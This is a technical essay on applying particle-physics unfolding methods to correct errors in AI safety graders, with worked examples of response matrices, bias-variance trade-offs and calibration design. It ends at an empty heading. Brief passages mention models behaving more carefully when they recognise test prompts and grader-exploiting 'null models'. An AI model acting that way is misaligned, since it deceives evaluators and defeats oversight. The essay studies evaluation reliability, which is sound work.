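# What particle-physics unfolding teaches about correcting noisy AI safety evaluation scores

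## Detector blurring and grader errors as one measurement problem

Unfolding means estimating a true distribution from measurements that an instrument has distorted. The term comes from particle physics, where no detector measures energies or angles exactly, so an experiment's histogram is a blurred version of the true one. Astronomers and opticians use some of the same algorithms under the name deconvolution.

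Safety evaluations of AI models have a similar problem. An evaluator sends a model a set of prompts, collects the responses, and has a grader score each one, for example as harmful or harmless. The grader is usually another language model, though it can be a simpler classifier or a person. Because the grader makes mistakes, the share of responses it marks as harmful is a distorted measurement of the share that are harmful. Physicists have published on unfolding since at least the 1980s, and much of what they have learned is about how a correction can make a measurement worse.

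### What a detector does to a distribution

Physicists at colliders such as the Large Hadron Collider record particle collisions, called events, and count how many fall into each interval, or bin, of some quantity. Schmitt (2016), in *Data Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics*, gives three reasons why these counts differ from those of an ideal detector. The detector has limited precision and efficiency, so it may place an event in the wrong bin or miss it. The counts also fluctuate by chance. Finally, other processes produce events, called background, that look like the ones of interest.

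Particle collisions produce sprays of particles called jets. Physicists measure a jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam in giga-electronvolts (GeV) and might count jets in bins 15 GeV wide. If the detector measures a 618 GeV jet as 597 GeV, the jet is counted in too low a bin. Even if upward and downward errors are equally likely for each jet, they don't cancel in the histogram. Low-momentum jets far outnumber high-momentum ones, so more jets are moved up from a lower bin than down from a higher one, and the measured counts at the high end are too large.

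A short equation captures the blurring. Write λ for the list of true counts that physicists would expect on average, one number per bin, and μ for the list of measured counts that they would expect on average. As Kuusela set out in *Introduction to Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics* (2025), the two obey

μ = Kλ

Here K is the response matrix. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the probability that the detector puts an event in bin i when the event truly belongs in bin j. The expected count in measured bin i is the sum, over every bin j, of Kᵢⱼ times the true count in bin j. An experiment records actual counts y, which scatter around the expected counts μ by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected count. Unfolding means working back from y and K to the true counts λ. Where background matters, Schmitt adds a term for it on the right-hand side of the equation.

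Physicists routinely correct for detector blurring by unfolding their measurements. For example, *Energy-energy correlators within Z-tagged jets in proton-proton collisions* (2026) unfolds three quantities at once: the angular distance between particles, the momentum of the jet, and a weight computed from the particles' momenta.

Not every comparison requires unfolding. A physicist who wants to test one theory can simulate how the detector would blur that theory's predictions and compare the result with the raw counts. *Unfolding as Quantum Annealing* (2019) treats unfolding as unnecessary in that case but essential for comparing measurements from different experiments, because each detector blurs differently. Kuusela also lists use in later analyses, easier interpretation, and comparison with theories not yet proposed as reasons to unfold, but calls the last one debatable because a future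 theorist could blur the new prediction instead. The strongest reason, comparing measurements from different instruments, applies to evaluators whenever two benchmarks use different graders, because the raw scores then differ partly for reasons unrelated to the models.

### The same equation for a grader

Each part of the physicist's problem has a counterpart in an evaluation.

| Particle physics | Safety evaluation |
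|---|---|
| Event | Transcript: a prompt and the model's response |
| Bin | Category, such as harmful, or a level on a scale |
| Detector | Grader |
| True histogram | True distribution: the shares that a reference procedure, such as careful human labelling, would give |
| Measured histogram | Graded distribution: the shares that the grader reports |
| Simulated events with known true bins | Calibration set: responses with both a human label and a grade |

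The response matrix carries over too. (Its name refers to how a detector responds to a particle, not to the responses of a language model.) For a yes-or-no grader it is a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose the grader has these probabilities:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Graded harmful | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Graded harmless | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The 0.90 is the grader's sensitivity, the share of truly harmful responses that it grades harmful. The 0.80 is its specificity, the share of truly harmless responses that it grades harmless. Suppose a model produces 1,000 responses, of which 100 are truly harmful. On average, the grader flags 0.90 × 100 = 90 of the harmful responses and 0.20 × 900 = 180 of the harmless ones. That makes 270 responses graded harmful, a reported rate of 27% when the true rate is 10%. The high end of the jet histogram is inflated for the same reason,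 because even a small error rate in a crowded category can add many false counts to a sparse one.

Each column of this table adds up to one, because every response gets some grade. In physics the columns usually add up to less than one, because detectors lose events. The same would happen with a grader that sometimes returned an unreadable verdict.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation for scales with any number of levels. The graded distribution is a weighted average of the matrix's columns, with the true shares as the weights. A five-level grader needs a five-by-five matrix.

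Real graders can be worse than the invented one. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of the grader behind an industry benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The grader, an ensemble of language models, passed 16.4% of violating responses as safe (a sensitivity of 83.6%) and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violating (a specificity of 62.1%). It had the best balance of errors among the candidates the team tried. The team had tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to increase false alarms.

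### Bias, variance and the total error

If the evaluator repeated the example above many times, each time with 1,000 new responses from a model whose long-run harmful response rate is 10%, the reported rate would vary from run to run and average 27%.

The *bias* of an estimate is the gap between its long-run average and the truth, here 17 percentage points. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the individual results from their own average. Its square root, the *standard error*, has the same units as the estimate and is about 1.4 points here. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance of the results from the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. In this example the bias contributes 289 squared points and the variance about 2.

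More data reduces only the sampling error, which is smaller than the bias. With 10,000 responses, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, but the bias stays at 17 points. An evaluator who reported 27% from 1,000 responses, with the usual 95% margin of about 2.8 points either way, would be off by six times that margin.

Solving μ = Kλ for λ removes this bias if K is right, but it increases the variance. With two categories and a decent grader, the increase is often tolerable. With many bins, it can make the solution useless, because very different true histograms can blur into almost the same measured one, and chance fluctuations in the counts then cause large errors in the solution. Physicists respond with regularization, which means adding an assumption about plausible answers, most often that the true distribution is smooth. Kuusela explains that regularization raises the bias and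 lowers the variance, with the aim of a lower mean squared error.

### Unfolding under another name

Machine-learning researchers arrived at this equation independently, through a task they call quantification, which means estimating the share of items in each class without needing to know the class of any particular item. A political scientist, for instance, may want the share of posts that favour a candidate. Bunse (2022), in *Unification of Algorithms for Quantification and Unfolding*, pointed out that physicists call this same task unfolding, and that the two literatures had developed largely apart.

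*Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (Bunse, Moreo and colleagues, 2023) made the match between unfolding and quantification more exact. When physicists cut a continuous quantity into bins, they create ordered classes, so unfolding corresponds to *ordinal* quantification, in which the classes have an order, as star ratings do. Both fields solve the same linear system, which the quantification literature writes as q = Mp, and both estimate the matrix M by the same count. Physicists record what fraction of the events from each true bin falls into each region of the measurements. If a trained classifier divides the measurements into those regions, the physicists' formulas become those of "adjusted classify and count", a standard quantification method.

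This matters for safety scores because a grader is a classifier. Reporting the raw share of responses graded harmful is called "classify and count" in the quantification literature. Bunse and colleagues note that practitioners often use it because they do not know that better methods exist. The team also tested physicists' regularized methods on product reviews, so those methods have already worked on text sorted by a classifier.

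Unfolding has also been applied to quantum computers. *Dealing with Quantum Computer Readout Noise Through High Energy Physics Unfolding Methods* (Benaissa and Ouadah, 2021) uses an iterative method from particle physics to correct readout errors on two IBM machines, following earlier work by the physicist Benjamin Nachman and colleagues. The step that reads out the computer's final state, sometimes wrongly, plays the role of the detector.

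### Where graders differ from detectors

Physicists estimate K from simulations. One program generates collisions and another passes them through a model of the detector. Each event's true bin is known because the first program generated it. According to *Response Matrix Estimation in Unfolding Differential Cross Sections* (Zhu, Marini and colleagues, 2025), physicists in most LHC analyses then count how many events from each true bin end up in each measured bin.

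The samples are very large. *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026) describes a public release of 12.8 billion generated events by ATLAS, one of the LHC experiments. These events don't include the detector simulation, which is the slow step. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023) reports that the full chain can take several minutes per event, yet the experiments need billions of simulated events. Even so, Zhu and colleagues find that simple counting gives a noisy matrix when the simulated sample is small.

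Evaluators usually have small samples. Maple and colleagues had 859 labelled responses. The main human-labelled set in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) has 200, which is too few for reliable estimates in most harm categories. If 50 labelled responses are truly harmful, an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 simulated events, the standard error would be 0.3 points.

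The labels can also be wrong, whereas the true bin of a simulated event is known for certain. In Maple and colleagues' study, nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the two component judgments, it was only 0.54 for whether a response treats the harm as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gives practical help. A single reviewer then labelled the rest.

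Evaluators have one advantage over physicists because they can run the actual grader on a calibration set, whereas unfolding relies on a simulation of the detector. *Machine Learning-based Unfolding for Cross Section Measurements* (2025) names as its key assumption that the detector's response is the same in simulated and real data, even though the true distributions may differ. Evaluators still have to assume that the grader errs in the same way on the calibration set as on the responses under test, which can fail when its errors change from one model to the next.

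The last difference is that developers can train a model, on purpose or by accident, to produce whatever a grader scores highly. Protons do not adapt to the detector, and decades of work on unfolding have produced no tested remedy for this problem. Maple and colleagues keep their grader's component models and prompts private because of this risk. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) cites work in which "null models", which give the same reply to every prompt, got high scores by exploiting regularities in the grader.

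### Corrections that already exist for graders

Several groups correct the scores of language-model graders, mostly without reference to physics. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares two kinds of method. One models misclassification with the grader's error rates, as K does. The other, prediction-powered inference, starts from the average grade and shifts it by the average gap between grades and human labels on a labelled subset. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, applies the yes-or-no correction based on sensitivity and specificity.

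The method closest to unfolding is in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which extends the correction to any number of categories. In its simulation, a grader's scores drift toward the middle of the scale, and the corrected distribution is much closer to the true one than the raw grades are. For scales with many or rare categories, the paper suggests simplifying the matrix's structure or merging categories. Neither step constrains the shape of the true distribution, whereas physicists assume that shape is smooth.

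*CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) is closer in approach to unfolding. It treats a language model's rating as a noisy sensor reading and uses prior assumptions to learn five parameters of the distortion from as few as five labels. However, those assumptions concern the distortion, and the method corrects ratings of individual reviews and video transcripts, not a distribution of safety scores. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) leaves ordered ratings to future work.

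As of late 2026, no published study appears to apply regularized unfolding to a safety grader, so the physicists' lessons transfer by argument rather than demonstration. Anything that follows from μ = Kλ alone, such as inversion amplifying noise, holds for graders as much as for detectors. But evaluators would have to retest, on a few hundred labels, the practices that physicists developed on millions of simulated events.

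## Defining the true behaviour and measuring the grader's errors

To estimate the response matrix, an evaluator has to decide what makes a response truly harmful before counting how often the grader misses one.

### What the true rate refers to

Physicists who unfold a measurement write down a definition of the distribution they want to estimate. In Kuusela's account, this is the *particle-level* distribution, which describes the particles before the detector blurs them, over a stated range. Kuusela's lectures give the example of a measurement of collision shapes by CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. CMS named the algorithm that groups particles into jets, set its radius parameter to 0.5, counted only jets above 30 GeV, and kept only events whose leading jet lay between 90 and 125 GeV. For another measurement, CMS used a radius of 0.7. A wider radius gathers more particles into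 each jet, so the same collisions have a different true distribution. Both definitions are valid, but a reader needs to know which one the physicists used.

An evaluator can write the same kind of definition. For the yes-or-no grader, the true rate might be the share of responses that at least two of three trained labellers would call harmful under a fixed rubric. The model would produce these responses to prompts drawn at random from a fixed pool, with a fixed system prompt and sampling temperature. Changing the rubric, the pool or the system prompt changes the true rate. The definition should also settle awkward cases in advance, such as a response that breaks off halfway.

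Correcting the grader gives no information about behaviour outside the test conditions. Suppose a model recognises test prompts and behaves more carefully on them. A perfect correction would recover the careful behaviour, because the true distribution describes how the model behaves on those prompts. To learn about deployment, the evaluator needs prompts and conditions closer to deployment, and more labels on the old prompts won't help.

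The correction also fails to account for problems that the labellers miss. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the gap between human and language-model ratings using features such as response length and sentiment. They argue that if the goal is agreement with people, evaluators should correct a grader relative to human judgments, not in absolute terms. If people and the grader both favour some feature, removing its influence from the grader alone would widen the gap between their ratings. But if the labellers and the grader both miss a harm that only a chemist would notice, a score corrected this way will not reflect it.

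### When labellers disagree

Some responses have no single correct label. Given a general account of how a poison works, one labeller might reasonably call it harmful, another might call it harmless, and a third might find both labels defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when evaluators force each labeller to pick one answer anyway. They propose asking instead for a *response set*, meaning every answer the labeller considers reasonable.

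Suppose 100 people must each label one response "harmful" or "harmless". Forty would accept only "harmful", 30 only "harmless", and 30 would accept either. If those last 30 all choose "harmless", the vote for "harmful" is 40% and the majority label is "harmless". If they all choose "harmful", the vote is 70% and the majority label becomes "harmful", although nobody's opinion has changed.

Guerdan and colleagues write this as a matrix equation much like μ = Kλ. Leaving aside careless errors, the distribution of forced choices is the distribution of response sets multiplied by a matrix of probabilities for how people choose within a set. With two answers and three possible response sets, the matrix has two rows and three columns, so it has no inverse, and infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices.

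The team then tested how much this matters when an evaluator chooses a grader. They used nine commercial language models as graders on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity and factual consistency. For each common measure of agreement with human labels, they picked the grader that scored best. They then compared it with the best available grader at deciding which outputs to filter and at estimating the share of outputs with a given property. Graders chosen using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen using response sets. On the task of rating how fluent summaries were, choosing the grader by a standard measure added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

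The existing human data contained only forced choices, so the team had to simulate the human response sets. They varied the probability that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The size of the harm therefore depends on a probability that the experiment did not measure for human labellers. It could be measured for the graders, and it varied widely across models, from 0.10 to 0.53 on the fluency task.

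Guerdan and colleagues recommend first removing the ambiguity from the task, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a stated meaning, and collecting response sets where that is impossible. An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In their experiments, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets.

Disagreement of this kind limits how precise any corrected score can be. Suppose 40 of the 100 truly harmful responses in the yes-or-no example are borderline, and so are 40 of the 900 harmless ones. The true rate could then be anywhere from 6% to 14%, depending on how the rubric resolves borderline cases, and a better grader or a larger sample would not narrow that range. An evaluator can either choose a rule for borderline cases and report the rate under it, or report both ends of the range.

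Careless labels cause a different problem by distorting the measured error rates. Suppose the true behaviour is defined by a three-person panel's verdict, but to save money a single labeller produces the calibration set and disagrees with the panel on 5% of responses in each class. Of 1,000 responses, this labeller marks 95 of the 100 harmful ones as harmful, along with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. If the labeller's errors are unrelated to the grader's, the grader flags about 86 of the 95 and 9 of the 45. Its sensitivity on these 140 responses appears to be 68%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. The apparent specificity changes little because the harmless class is so large. The risk is realistic, since Maple and colleagues relied on a single reviewer for most of their labels.

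### Efficiency and purity

After settling the definition, the evaluator has to choose which responses to label, and that choice determines which of two quantities the labels can estimate.

Physicists define *efficiency* as the share of true events of some kind that the detector records or a selection keeps, and *purity* as the share of selected events that really are of that kind. Kuusela's formula for the detector's response includes efficiency as a separate factor, the probability of observing an event at all given its true value. For a grader that flags harmful responses, efficiency is the sensitivity, P(graded harmful | truly harmful). Purity is P(truly harmful | graded harmful), which machine-learning researchers call precision.

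Efficiency belongs to the grader, whereas purity depends also on how common harm is. The yes-or-no grader, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, gives these averages per 1,000 responses:

| True harmful rate | Flagged | Truly harmful among the flagged | Purity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 207 | 9 | 4% | 90% |
| 10% | 270 | 90 | 33% | 90% |
| 50% | 550 | 450 | 82% | 90% |

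An evaluator who measured purity on one model and applied it to another could be badly wrong. At a true rate of 10%, a third of the flagged responses and 1.4% of the unflagged ones are harmful. Applying those two figures to the model with a true rate of 50% gives an estimate of 19%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a simulation in which the true rate was 50% in the test set and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Methods that rely on P(truth | grade) became biased whenever the two rates differed, as did the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased, but the simulated grader had the same error rates in both sets, as this correction assumes.

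Labelling only the responses the grader flagged finds harm more often. In the example, one in three flagged responses is harmful, compared with one in ten among all responses. But these labels can measure only purity, not how much harm the grader missed, because the flagged responses contain 90 harmful ones whether the 730 unflagged responses contain another 10 or another 200.

To estimate the response matrix, the evaluator also has to label some unflagged responses. The simplest method is to label a random sample of all responses. Another is to label, say, 100 of the 270 flagged responses and 100 of the 730 unflagged ones, then weight each label by the number of responses it represents, here 2.7 and 7.3. Without the weights, the expected counts would give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 60%, instead of the true 90% and 80%. Medical statisticians call this mistake verification bias,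 because it arises when doctors run a definitive test mainly on patients whose first test was positive.

Even with the right weights, measuring missed harm precisely takes many labels. The 100 labelled responses that the grader did not flag contain one or two harmful ones on average. About 23% of such samples contain none, and the estimated sensitivity is then 100%. If a sample contains three, the estimate is about 80%.

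### Dividing the labels between classes

An evaluator can sometimes control how many truly harmful and truly harmless responses the calibration set contains, for instance by labelling until each class reaches a quota. Equal numbers are rarely the best choice. When 90% of responses are harmless, an error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the expected share of flagged responses by 0.9 points, while the same error in the sensitivity shifts it by only 0.1 points.

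*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a rule for the split that approximately minimises the length of the confidence interval:

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) √κ · m₁

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of truly harmful and truly harmless responses to label, and p is the share of test responses that the grader flags. The ratio κ is the false-alarm rate divided by the miss rate, or (1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity). An evaluator first labels a pilot set of about ten responses per class to get a rough estimate of κ, then uses it to divide the remaining labels between the classes.

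For the yes-or-no grader, p is 0.27 and κ is 0.20/0.10 = 2, so the rule gives 3.8 harmless labels per harmful one, or 159 and 41 from a budget of 200. However, the rule's derivation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, which would put p close to the true rate. This grader's many false alarms raise p well above the true rate of 10%, and minimising the variance directly gives a ratio of 12 to 1.

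The table compares four ways to divide 200 labels. It shows the standard error that the calibration labels alone contribute to the corrected rate, in percentage points.

| Harmless / harmful labels | True rate 10% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100, equal split | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 159 / 41, approximate rule | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 180 / 20, typical random sample at a 10% rate | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 185 / 15, exact optimum at a 10% rate | 3.9 | 5.9 |

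The exact optimum is barely better than the approximate rule at the rate it was designed for, and much worse if the evaluator later reuses the calibration set on a more harmful model. A plain random sample has the same weakness. The approximate rule is the better compromise for a calibration set that will be used on several models.

These errors are all large compared with a true rate of 10%. If an evaluator ignored the grader and labelled 200 random responses from the model under test, the standard error would be only 2.1 points. Calibrating a grader this weak is worthwhile only if the evaluator can reuse the calibration labels for many models. Even then, the evaluator would need about 3,100 labels to get a standard error of one point.

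The errors of a five-level grader are harder to measure. Its response matrix has 20 free probabilities, compared with two for a yes-or-no grader. A random sample of 200 responses would contain about four from a level that holds 2% of the total, so quotas for the rare levels are almost unavoidable.

### Repeated grades and related transcripts

A language-model grader can return different grades for the same transcript, so evaluators often grade each transcript several times and average the grades or take a majority vote. Whether this improves accuracy depends on why the grader errs.

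*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence here, though it concerns essays rather than safety. The audit's hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed before data collection. Twelve language models from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also graded 1,400 English essays. Each model graded every essay three times.

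The models differed mainly in severity. On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so validating a grader by correlation alone would have missed the largest error in the study.

Repeated grading did little to reduce these errors. Sunkavalli divided the variance of the scores by source and found that 7.8% came from differences between repeated grades of the same essay, 16.7% from differences in severity between models, and 14.3% from disagreements between models about particular essays. Averaging more grades from one model reduces only the first source. Much of the 7.8% came from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and one model gave identical grades every time at temperature zero.

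Not all graders are this consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found low consistency across repeated runs on several text-generation tasks, with ratings "almost arbitrary in the worst case". An evaluator should therefore measure the grader's consistency on the rubric being used.

The response matrix describes the whole grading procedure, including the prompt, the temperature and any voting. If the yes-or-no grader's errors were independent from one call to the next, a majority vote over three calls would raise its sensitivity from 90% to 97% and its specificity from 80% to 90%, and the reported rate would fall from 27% to 19%. If the grader misjudged the same transcripts every time, voting would change nothing. Real graders fall between these two cases, so an evaluator who plans to use three-call votes should also calibrate on them, counting the three grades of each transcript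 as one labelled response.

Labelling several transcripts from the same prompt raises a similar problem. If a grader misreads one reply to a question about locks, it will probably misread the next one too. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the grader's errors on the same prompt. With 200 transcripts from 20 prompts and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the labels carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. Labelling one transcript from each of 200 prompts is better. An evaluator who can't do that should compute uncertainties by resampling whole prompts, much as Sunkavalli resampled whole essays.

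### When the grader changes

When a provider updates a model, the grader's errors can change even if the rubric doesn't. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all five by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points, between two versions of Claude Opus. Sunkavalli accessed every model through one hosting platform, so the results cannot separate changes in the models from changes in the software that runs them, but an evaluator has to recalibrate in either case.

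Calibrations did not transfer well between rubrics either. When Sunkavalli asked the models for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same essays, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

Sunkavalli also tested some remedies, in analyses added after the pre-registration. Adjusting each model's average score to match human scores on 10 essays cut the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 167. Using 30 essays cut it to 162, and using 100 cut it to 160. A small set is therefore enough to remove an average offset, but most of the error on individual essays remains. Pass rates can improve much more than individual scores do. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, so its pass rate was 55 percentage points too low. After adjustment on 100 essays, it wrongly failed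 10% and wrongly passed 16%. It still misjudged about a quarter of the essays, but its pass rate was only 6 percentage points too high.

To detect a change in the grader's version, an evaluator can regrade a fixed set of transcripts on a schedule. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. A yes-or-no grader needs a larger set, because each grade carries less information than a score out of 1,000. Suppose that, among all truly harmless responses, an update makes the grader flag 12% that it used to pass and pass 2% that it used to flag, so its specificity falls from 80% to 70%. Detecting that drop 80% of the time takes about 110 truly harmless transcripts. In the running example, the drop would raise the reported rate from 27% to 36% with no change in the model under test.

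## Correcting a yes-or-no score

With two categories, the response equation μ = Kλ reduces to one line. Let θ be the true harmful rate and p the share of all responses that the grader flags. The flagged responses are the harmful ones that the grader catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so on average

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

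p = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is a straight line. When no response is harmful, p equals the false-alarm rate, and it rises from there in proportion to θ. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it for disease screening in 1978. It gives the same answer as inverting the two-by-two response matrix. For the earlier grader, which flagged 27% of responses, it gives (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 10%, the true rate.

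The denominator is Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. When J is 0, the flagged share carries no information about the true rate (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found J values as low as 0.09 and as high as 0.67 for two language-model graders marking two other models' answers to biology and mathematics questions.

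### The variance, term by term

If a better grader than the earlier one has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and the model's true harmful rate is 5%, then 100 of 2,000 transcripts are harmful. The grader flags 90 of these and 190 of the 1,900 harmless ones, for a total of 280, or 14%. The correction gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 5%.

That calculation uses the grader's exact error rates, but an evaluator has only estimates of them. Three estimated numbers go into the formula, and a small error in each shifts the answer by a different amount. An error of one percentage point in p shifts the corrected rate by 1/J points. The same error in the specificity shifts it by (1 − θ)/J, and in the sensitivity by −θ/J. Squaring each of these factors, multiplying it by the variance of the estimate it applies to, and adding the results gives the variance of the corrected rate:

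Var ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of graded transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ are, as before, the numbers of harmless and harmful calibration responses. With 100 calibration labels per class, the example gives:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance (squared percentage points) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
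| Flagged share, from 2,000 transcripts | 0.94 | 7% |
| Specificity, from 100 harmless labels | 12.69 | 93% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 harmful labels | 0.04 | 0.3% |
| Total | 13.67 | |

The standard error is therefore about 3.7 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from −2% to 12%, so the data are compatible with no harm. Grading a million more transcripts would shrink only the first term and reduce the standard error to 3.6 points.

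The specificity matters so much because most flags are false alarms. The corrected rate is 10.6% if the grader passes 95 of the 100 harmless calibration responses instead of the expected 90, and −1.3% if it passes 85.

Medical surveys have the same problem. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which an earlier study measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

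A large survey does not remove the uncertainty about a test's specificity. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reanalysed a Spanish COVID-19 survey of 61,075 people, assuming that 5% tested positive. The test's estimated specificity was 100%, with an interval from 96.5% to 100%. At the reported sensitivity of 82.1%, the corrected rate is 6.1% if the specificity is 100% and 1.9% if it is 96.5%. An interval that treats the specificity as known to be 100% covers only a narrow range around 6.1%.

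### Intervals and impossible values

A corrected rate can be negative, as with the 85 correct calibration responses. This happens whenever the grader flags a smaller share of the test responses than its estimated false-alarm rate. In the worked example it would happen about one time in ten. Many evaluators then report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using the correction to estimate how often reviewers of the same paper made similar points. Replacing a negative value with zero is sensible for a single result, since no true rate is below zero. But it biases an average over many harm categories upwards, because it reduces only the errors that make rates too low. An evaluator who plans to average should keep the negative values until the average has been calculated.

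The simple interval above is also unreliable in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* attributes the known poor performance of Rogan and Gladen's own interval to its normal approximation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a later version that adds one imaginary correct grade and one imaginary error to each calibration class. This version also adjusts the test counts in a similar way, shifts the centre of the interval slightly, and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%. In the worked example, this interval runs from 0% to 11.1%.

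The paper tests the method in a simulation with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, 100 from each class. It runs the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates from 0 to 1. The paper measures the rate of correct answers, but the mathematics is the same for harmful ones. The adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except near a true rate of 75%, where this grader's false alarms and misses cancel.

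The second test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. GPT-4.1-mini graded the same pairs, and the goal was to estimate six models' win rates according to the human votes. The team used a random 10% of the pairs for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, and their average lengths ranged from 0.18 to 0.27. An interval of length 0.27 around a win rate of 50% runs from 36.5% to 63.5%, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality. The calibration and test pairs came from the same pool, so the experiment did not test whether a calibration set works on data from outside that pool.

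Correcting the score can make the estimate worse. The example grader's two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 50%, so near that rate the raw score is already close to correct and the correction mostly adds noise. With 100 calibration labels per class and 2,000 transcripts, the raw score has the lower mean squared error for true rates between about 36% and 64%. At a true rate of 5%, the correction is far better because the raw score is off by nine percentage points.

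### Comparison with hand labelling alone

For this grader too, hand labelling alone is more precise. Labelling 200 random transcripts gives a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the correction. About 35 random labels would match the correction's precision. This comparison also understates the labelling the correction needs, because finding 100 harmful responses by random labelling would take about 2,000 labels at a 5% rate. In practice, the harmful half of such a calibration set has to come from another source, such as a less safe model.

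For a fair comparison, suppose the evaluator labels m random transcripts and can grade an unlimited number. The calibration set then contains about θm harmful and (1 − θ)m harmless responses, and the first term of the variance vanishes. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, J is 2q − 1, and the other two terms combine into

Var(correction) = q(1 − q) / [m(2q − 1)²]

Hand labelling alone has variance θ(1 − θ)/m. The correction is therefore more precise when

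θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

With q = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.09/0.64, or 0.141. The true rate must then lie between about 17% and 83%, which excludes most rare harms. With only 2,000 graded transcripts and 200 labels, the range narrows to between 22% and 78%.

The left-hand side is at most 0.25, so a grader with q below about 0.854 does worse than hand labelling at every true rate. So does the benchmark grader that Maple and colleagues measured. For rare harms, the condition is approximately that the grader's error rate is lower than the rate of harm. At a true rate of 5%, q must be at least 96%, and at 1% it must be at least 99%.

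The correction performs worse partly because it uses the labelled transcripts only to measure the grader's errors, even though a random sample of them also shows how common harm is.

Reusing the labels across models can make up for this. Suppose an evaluator has ten models, each with a true rate of 5%, and can collect 2,000 labels. Labelling 200 transcripts from each model gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points per model. Pooling the 2,000 labels into one calibration set and running the grader on 2,000 transcripts per model reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, and an eleventh model would need no new labels. However, any mistake in the pooled error rates, such as one that arises because the grader's errors differ between models, affects all the results together.

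### Prediction-powered inference

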